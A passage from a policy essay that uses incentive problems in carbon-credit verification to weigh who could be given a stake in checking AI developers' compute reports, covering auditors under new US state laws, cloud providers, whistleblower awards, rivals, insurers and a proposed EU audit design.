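Some insurers have been selective about which credits they cover. Payne Institute's *Two Insurance Innovations for Energy Transition* describes a policy against fraud and negligence that initially covered only one portfolio of credits, which the finance firm Respira had checked again after the usual verification. This selection probably keeps out some bad projects, but the worst credits remain uninsured, and buyers who only need a certificate can still buy them.

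Changemakr Asia's *Insurers hope new policies covering carbon credits will restore trust* describes insurance policies that pay out if fraud comes to light, including over-crediting by a developer. According to the article, cover generally costs 3% to 8% of a credit's price. That is 21 to 56 cents at the average price it cites, $6.97.

An insurer's interest in accuracy depends on what triggers a payment. If the policy pays only for fraud or formal invalidation, the insurer loses nothing when a registry approves a generous baseline. An insurer that had covered Kariba's retired credits against invalidation might have owed nothing, because Verra let them stand, and would have had a financial reason to welcome that ruling.

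Insurance can also make buyers less careful. California wanted emitters to worry about bad credits, but an insured emitter can leave that to its insurer. This works well if the insurer examines projects more closely than the buyer would have, but if invalidations are rare, the insurer can make money without examining projects closely. Data on premiums and payouts would settle the matter, but they are not public for these policies, so the effect on accuracy remains unproven.

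### Paying registries and auditors differently

Isometric, a newer registry, charges buyers instead of developers. The flat fee, which also covers the audit, depends on the type of project but not on the number or price of credits. Ostfeld argues that buyers have the strongest reason to demand rigorous checks because their reputations suffer if credits prove worthless.

The flat fee removes the registry's gain from each extra credit. But the argument about buyers is weaker, since many companies have been content with cheap certificates. A registry that depends on buyers for income could come under pressure to please them, and they might just as easily want more credits as better ones. Isometric's customers may well be more careful than most, because they chose a registry that advertises its rigour.

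Ostfeld did not fully evaluate Isometric's results. Even a good record would be hard to attribute to the fee, because Isometric differs from Verra in other ways. Isometric employs its own scientists to write methods, publishes its data and accepts only projects that remove carbon from the atmosphere. This excludes forest protection, where baselines have caused many problems.

Transparency International U.S. wants to change the incentives throughout the market. Ostfeld's paper, published in December 2025, recommends that:

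- registries should not depend on fees for each credit issued;
- auditors should come from a qualified pool by random selection, and developers should not pay them directly;
- auditors should have an incentive to find problems, and a second auditor should review each detailed check;
- companies with a direct financial stake in credits should have no seats or votes on a registry's board.

In a separate factsheet, Transparency International U.S. adds that auditors who repeatedly approve over-credited projects should face professional sanctions. This would give auditors a reason to reject numbers that are too high, but someone would have to decide which projects were over-credited, often years later and on disputed evidence.

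The Gujarat experiment supports assigning auditors and paying them from a central pool. Rewarding a carbon auditor for finding problems is riskier, because the registry can't easily tell a sound objection to a baseline from one the auditor raised to earn a bonus.

California already rewards developers who use a second auditor with a shorter liability period. At the prices above, a project with 100,000 credits would gain $10,000 to $15,000. But the developer still chooses both auditors, and both apply the same method.

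Verra objected to the cost and complexity of random assignment. Gary Kalman, who directs Transparency International U.S., believes that supporters of carbon markets have a larger, private fear that accurate numbers would make the markets financially unviable (ImpactAlpha, *Addressing conflicts of interest in the voluntary carbon market*).

Suppose a project sells credits at $6.97 and only 16% of them are real, the share that Probst and colleagues estimated for their sample. If the registry issued only the real ones, the developer would have to charge about $44 each to earn the same income. Some buyers would pay that, but many would buy fewer credits or none. The surviving projects would have a better claim to the money, but some useful ones might close too.

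### Lawsuits and limits on claims

Customers can also penalise companies that buy bad credits by suing them over their advertising. In *Dib v. Apple*, the plaintiffs challenged Apple's use of credits to call certain watches "carbon neutral". The Environmental Defense Fund told the court that such claims are never misleading if they rely on credits from programmes that follow standard industry practice, such as Verra's. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Should Climate Claims Be Immune from Greenwashing Allegations?*, the judge was sympathetic to this view and dismissed the case.

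The Environmental Defense Fund had praised California's rule for making companies more diligent about the credits they choose. But the defence it proposed in the Apple case would make companies in the voluntary market less diligent, because they could rely on the registry's approval and would have no legal reason to check the credits themselves. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy article warns that the defence would in effect end credit buyers' liability for misleading climate claims.

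It is reasonable to object that a company following accepted practice may not have known its credits were bad, and that the threat of lawsuits could discourage careful buyers as well as careless ones. But if courts accept registry approval as a complete defence, careful buyers will gain no legal advantage over careless ones.

Since September 2026, European Union consumer law has prohibited companies from claiming that a product is climate neutral on the basis of offsetting, regardless of the quality of the credits. The ban removes one reason to buy cheap credits, but it doesn't reward companies for finding accurate ones. It is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

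Ostfeld recommends a "climate contribution" model, in which companies pay for climate projects without claiming to have cancelled out their own emissions. A company that reports spending €1 million on protecting a forest doesn't need the largest possible number of tonnes, so it no longer gains from over-crediting. Developers may still gain, because companies could prefer those who promise more tonnes for the money.

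## Who could be given a stake in accurate compute reports?

Unlike a carbon baseline, a compute report can be checked against logs, invoices and meter readings, but someone still needs a reason to check. Auditors, cloud providers, employees, rivals, insurers, customers and foreign governments could each have a reason, but in most cases only if a law or contract gave them one.

### Auditors and the new American laws

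An auditor with access to a developer's records can see more than any other outsider. The auditor's stake in accuracy depends on how the work is assigned and paid for.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require audits of AI developers, when its governor signed SB 315, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2028, developers of these models must have an independent audit every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an audit. Both states ask large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate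 Frontier AI*.

Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably needed for the work, and the lead auditor must sign the findings. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

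The audit covers the developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk and the transparency reports it publishes with new models. Neither has to include a compute figure. An auditor could still ask for compute records to check that the developer had not left out a model above the threshold, but the act does not direct auditors to do this. A developer that wrongly puts its only large model just below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, would never hire an auditor.

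California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. They can't audit their own work, and they must keep evidence for ten years. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

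An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way. An auditor can therefore apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends, which matters because developers need the same technical skills.

The second law lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company they assess. The law encourages audits by making them relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm caused by an AI system.

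At the end of the same month, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who will report to a committee of the company's board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

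| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Main independence rule | Is the compute figure covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No financial interest; fee can't depend on the result | Not expressly |
| California AB 1405 | Not specified | The audited company may | No audits of the auditor's own work | Only if another state law calls for it |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may | No dependence on the company; fee can't depend on the result | Not expressly |
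| White House accord | Left to each company | Not specified | Reports to an independent board committee | Not among the commitments |

These rules would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor would still have to worry about losing next year's contract. Auditors in Gujarat did not need a bonus to invent readings for factories that could replace them.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to result-neutral fees, and add that auditors may also fear losing access to a developer's systems. They list several other possible payers, including insurers, pools run by regulators, industry-wide levies and business customers. They don't recommend a particular one because evidence on how well they work is limited, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. None of the American measures in the table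 adopts any of these alternatives.

The proposal is more useful on auditors' access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its compute, and they define four levels of assurance, ranging from relying heavily on what the company provides to being able to rule out significant deception. They say the highest level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible for a whole company. Checking a single compute total is much narrower, so auditors could probably reach a high level of confidence in it sooner.

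Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced models, and many experts own shares in the companies they might audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from holding shares in a client, but letting other team members hold them if they disclose it. The shortage makes this compromise understandable, though several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain business from more auditing. Compute audits also need people who understand computing clusters and accounts, which should widen the pool of possible auditors.

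### Cloud providers with a duty of their own

A cloud provider already keeps accurate billing records, but gains nothing by showing them to a regulator. A law could change this by requiring the provider to report large rentals and fining it for leaving one out. The provider would then have its own reason to report, separate from its customer's.

American officials have considered making cloud providers identify customers who buy large amounts of compute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to propose that cloud providers report foreign customers who trained certain large models, and the department published a draft rule in January 2024. The rule was aimed at cyberattacks from abroad, so it would not have checked American developers' own reports. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough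 compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to keep records. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

A reporting duty would have to be based on something the provider can observe, such as chip-hours. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 2.8 million hours at that speed to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold. If providers reported every customer who used more chip-hours than that within, say, six months, no developer could train a model above the threshold on such chips at one provider without appearing in a report. At 40% utilisation, a real training run of that size would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, well above the reporting limit.

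Many reports would concern companies that had not trained any such model, because a popular chatbot can use millions of chip-hours answering questions. The regulator should therefore begin by asking the customer what the chips were doing, rather than accusing it, and could then compare the answer with any compute report the customer had filed.

A developer that needed 6.9 million hours could also split them among three providers and stay below the threshold at each. To catch this, the regulator would have to add up each customer's rentals across providers, including small rentals and those by its subsidiaries. Renting from a provider outside the regulator's reach would be harder to catch, unless providers that serve the local market had to report their worldwide activity.

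The penalty must outweigh the customer's value to the provider. 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million by the rough figure quoted earlier, and the provider's profit is only part of that. A fine of several million dollars might be large enough for a single rental, but a provider could tolerate more risk for a customer that spends billions. The duty would add little when Google trains a model on its own chips, because one company would file both reports.

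### Employees and the price of a tip

Employees can see details missing from invoices, such as which runs failed, which ones produced the final model and whether somebody altered the logs. They are the only people on this list who might know that a false figure was deliberate. Under present law, they gain little from reporting it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added protections for AI whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, covered employees can sue an employer that retaliates and can recover their legal fees. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

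In California and Illinois, the special protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the cluster, or an accountant who pays for it, may know the compute total better than anyone on the safety team but fall outside this definition. Under the Illinois act, these employees keep whatever rights they have under the state's general whistleblower law. A law aimed at compute reports should explicitly protect them, along with contractors and the cloud provider's staff.

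The European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reports of AI Act violations in November 2025. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting such violations. The law covers more kinds of worker than the American definitions do, but the EU rules do not promise whistleblowers a share of any fine.

Two American schemes pay whistleblowers. One, the False Claims Act, lets a private person sue on the federal government's behalf when someone has made a false claim for its money or lied to avoid paying money owed to it. The person who sues receives 15–25% of the money recovered if the government joins the case, and 25–30% if it doesn't. The Justice Department reported more than $2.9 billion in settlements and judgments under the act in the 2024 fiscal year, including over $2.4 billion from cases that whistleblowers had started.

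The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected when their tips lead to penalties above $1 million. The largest award it has announced so far was nearly $279 million, in 2023.

Neither scheme fits a false compute report well. The False Claims Act would not normally cover one, because a developer that understates its compute is usually neither claiming federal money nor avoiding a payment it owes the government. The act could apply if a federal contract made payment conditional on an accurate report. The SEC might pursue a developer that deceived investors about its compute, but a developer can mislead a safety regulator without telling investors anything false.

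A legislature could write a similar award into an AI law. The table applies the SEC's percentages to fines mentioned earlier.

| Fine | Award at 10–30% |
|---|---|
| Illinois, California or New York, first violation: $1 million at most | Nothing, because the penalty must exceed $1 million |
| Illinois or New York, repeat violation: $3 million | $300,000–$900,000 |
| EU, small developer: €15 million | €1.5 million–€4.5 million |
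| EU, developer with €10 billion turnover: €300 million | €30 million–€90 million |

The American awards look small compared with what an employee might lose. An engineer with $2 million in company shares could lose more from a scandal than a successful tip would earn, and might never find another job in the industry. Like investors in C-Quest, employees who own shares benefit from a false number until somebody discovers it. Where maximum fines are low, it would help to set a fixed minimum award and fund it separately from the fine.

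Awards don't need to persuade many people. Suppose that n employees know about a false report, and each independently has a probability q of reporting it with enough proof to bring a fine. The chance that at least one does so is

p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In the earlier example, honest reporting would be cheaper for a small developer facing the maximum fine if its chance of being caught exceeded about 12%. Reaching that chance requires a q of about 0.6% with 20 insiders, or 2.5% with five. The required q is likely to be higher in practice, because insiders share a culture and may all believe the same excuse, so they probably don't decide independently.

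Awards might also lead someone to wait for a violation to grow before reporting it, or to make an accusation over an honest disagreement about what counts as training. Paying only for tips that lead to a proven violation deters weak claims, but it leaves the whistleblower waiting without income, perhaps for years.

### Rival developers

Rivals have the motive and expertise to challenge an understated figure, and may have hired some of the people who trained the model. But they can't see the compute report.

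Illinois will give rivals a little more information. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have done so. The statement identifies the company, its offices and its main owners. It contains no compute figure, but rivals can tell from the list which competitors claim the law doesn't cover them. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, on top of any other penalties.

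Illinois and New York both expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations, so a rival that suspects a false claim can only report it to the authorities. American law does let companies sue competitors over false advertising, which would help if a developer publicly boasted about training a powerful model with little compute, but not if the false figure appeared only in a confidential filing.

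Large companies could use a right to sue to burden a start-up with legal costs and extract technical details from its records. A safer version would let a company submit evidence about a competitor and require the regulator to give a reasoned answer, but only the regulator would see the competitor's records.

Rivals may also prefer not to challenge one another. SB 813, as posted on GovBuddy, requires California's working groups on audit standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. The signatories of the White House accord likewise agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Engineers know what is practical, and the companies may want strict standards. But developers who all expect to be near a threshold could also agree on a way to count compute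 that suits them, much as carbon project developers helped write the methods they used.

### Insurers and customers

Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for auditing services, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. This gives insurers a reason to want accurate reports of safety practices, but less reason to want accurate compute reports. An insurer that covers harm caused by a model wants to know how dangerous the model is, which hardly depends on whether training took 9 × 10²⁴ or 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

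A contract could create the link if the developer guaranteed the accuracy of its compute reports when it bought the policy. The insurer might then be able to refuse a later claim if the reports were inaccurate. That would give it a strong reason to examine the logs, but only after a disaster. Until then, it would be collecting premiums and might prefer not to annoy the client. An insurer would have more reason to investigate early if it had to pay the developer's customers when a regulator withdrew a misreported model.

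Insurers can't have a stake in accurate compute reports if they refuse to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require AI companies that sell to the public sector to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. They also want public buyers to make audits a condition of purchase.

A business customer could ask its supplier to guarantee that the supplier had filed every compute report the law required, and to pay a refund or compensation if it hadn't. A bank or government department that spends enough might also negotiate a right to have an auditor inspect the records, but a small company that buys access on standard terms couldn't.

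This would turn a customer's mild preference for the truth into a financial claim. But the claim has value only once the falsehood is discovered, and a customer that depends on the model may not want to trigger an investigation that could shut the model down. Governments are the most promising customers because they can write the same condition into thousands of contracts. In the United States, such a condition could also make the False Claims Act apply, including its awards for whistleblowers.

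### Other states

Under an international agreement to limit or report large training runs, each country would want to know whether the others were cheating. A government that made its own companies slow down would lose if a foreign competitor hid a run. That government could check for hidden runs using trade data, satellite images and intelligence, as well as any records the agreement provided.

Inspections of this kind exist for other technologies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks countries' declarations of nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets any member demand a short-notice inspection in another, but no member did in the convention's first 25 years. An accusation can damage relations, expose intelligence sources and invite an inspection in return, so a government may keep quiet even when it has a clear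 interest in the truth.

Governments are also unreliable checkers of their own companies under such an agreement. A country might welcome under-reporting by a national champion, just as a carbon registry had reason to welcome a developer's larger claim. A useful check would have to come from a foreign inspector or an international body, which raises the technical difficulties that Baker and colleagues described.

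Authorities could cooperate more modestly without a treaty. A developer that trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP must report the total to the European Commission, and the same figure would suggest that the model is covered in Illinois, California and New York. The Commission could share the figure with those states if the developer agreed or a suitable legal agreement allowed it. The states couldn't treat a mismatch as proof of misreporting, because the laws define the total differently. The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, while Illinois lists the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

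### A combined design

A checker needs a reason to care, access to the records and a legal role, and no candidate has all three. A regulator could build a workable system by combining three of the candidates. The version below is for the EU, the only jurisdiction discussed here where developers must file a compute figure.

1. Every developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP files a compute report, although the extra safety duties still begin at 10²⁵.
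2. The AI Office assigns an auditor at random from an accredited pool and pays a flat fee from a levy on the industry.
3. For one audit in five, a second team compares the result with records obtained directly from cloud providers or electricity companies. Auditors whose figures hold up earn more.
4. Anyone whose tip leads to a proven violation receives 10–30% of the fine, or a fixed minimum if that is higher.

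The lower filing line addresses a weakness in the Illinois law, which lets a developer avoid the audit by claiming to be just under the threshold. With the lower line, a developer whose model took 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to cut the reported figure by more than half to avoid the audit, which is much harder to explain than a 6% error. Developers could still lie to get below the lower line, but those whose models are actually just above it have no safety duties to avoid.

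The levy must not rise with reported compute, because every developer would then have a reason to under-report. Verra's fee on each credit creates the opposite incentive, to issue more credits. A levy based on revenue avoids this problem. Illinois already makes large developers pay a share of the cost of administering its act, and the EU charges very large online platforms for their supervision. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models, but the levy and the awards would need new legislation.

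The following calculation shows whether the design would deter the small developer from the earlier example, which would save €2 million by avoiding the safety duties. It assumes a one-in-five chance of a back-check, which would find 80% of false reports, and a 5% chance of a successful tip. Back-checks alone would therefore catch 16% of false reports. If the auditor finds half of false reports, multiplying the chances of escaping the auditor, a back-check and a tip gives the developer a 0.5 × 0.84 × 0.95, or about 40%, chance of escaping all three.

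| Chance that the auditor finds a false report | Overall chance of detection | Does lying pay with a €15 million fine? | Does lying pay with a €1.5 million fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | No | No, narrowly |
| 10% | 28% | No | Yes |
| 0% | 20% | No | Yes |

The probabilities are guesses, and a clever forgery might fool both the auditor and the second team. Still, the break-even points are about 12% for the larger fine and 57% for the smaller. If the Commission were willing to impose a heavy fine, back-checks and tips could therefore deter this developer even if the auditor were useless. With light fines, deterrence would depend almost entirely on the auditor.

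**Cost.** The earlier forecasts implied about 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and the lower filing line might add four or five. If an audit of compute alone cost €100,000 and a back-check €50,000, 37 audits and seven back-checks would cost about €4 million a year. Staff, accreditation and minimum awards would add €2.5 million, for a total of €6.5 million, or roughly €175,000 per model. That is around 2.5% of the estimated $7 million cost of the smallest training runs above the threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest. The audit price is an assumption that a pilot with a few developers could test.

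Even a modest levy would pay for more staff than the Commission can now spare. But it would fund only checks on compute, and the AI Office and any broader audit would still have the harder work of judging risk. If thresholds based on training compute become less useful, some of this money would be better spent elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer questions have become more important relative to initial training. The Commission counts the compute used for reinforcement learning but not the compute used to answer questions.

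Developers would object to showing their logs to an auditor who might visit a competitor the following month, because the logs could reveal trade secrets. The auditor could limit the intrusion by asking only for chip-hours and utilisation, not for a model's architecture or the contents of its training data. The Illinois act lets developers insist that auditors read sensitive material on site and take no copies. That protects secrets but would severely hamper a back-check, because the second team needs to know what the first one saw. A better compromise would be to keep sealed copies of the relevant logs on the developer's premises for several years, while the regulator holds a digital fingerprint that would reveal any changes.

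Back-checks would also be weaker for developers that own their data centres, because electricity readings probably can't settle a dispute over a few per cent. This weakness is tolerable at the present threshold because these developers are mostly larger companies with models far above it. It would matter more if the EU raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Random assignment removes an auditor's fear of losing a client, but companies could still capture auditors who hope to work for them. Auditors are likely to earn less than they could at a leading developer, and with a small pool, the same people would audit the same companies repeatedly. A one-year ban on joining an audited company, which California dropped, would reduce this pressure but make auditors harder to recruit.

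The industry could also influence the people who run the system. Developers that pay the levy will want a say in its size, and a regulator that needs good relations with them may audit them leniently. The law could set the levy for several years at a time and assign the back-checks to a body outside the AI Office, such as a group of universities. That body could publish, without naming developers, how many reports it checked and how far the corrected totals differed from the filed ones. If the totals matched perfectly for a long time, that would be a reason to review the body's own work.
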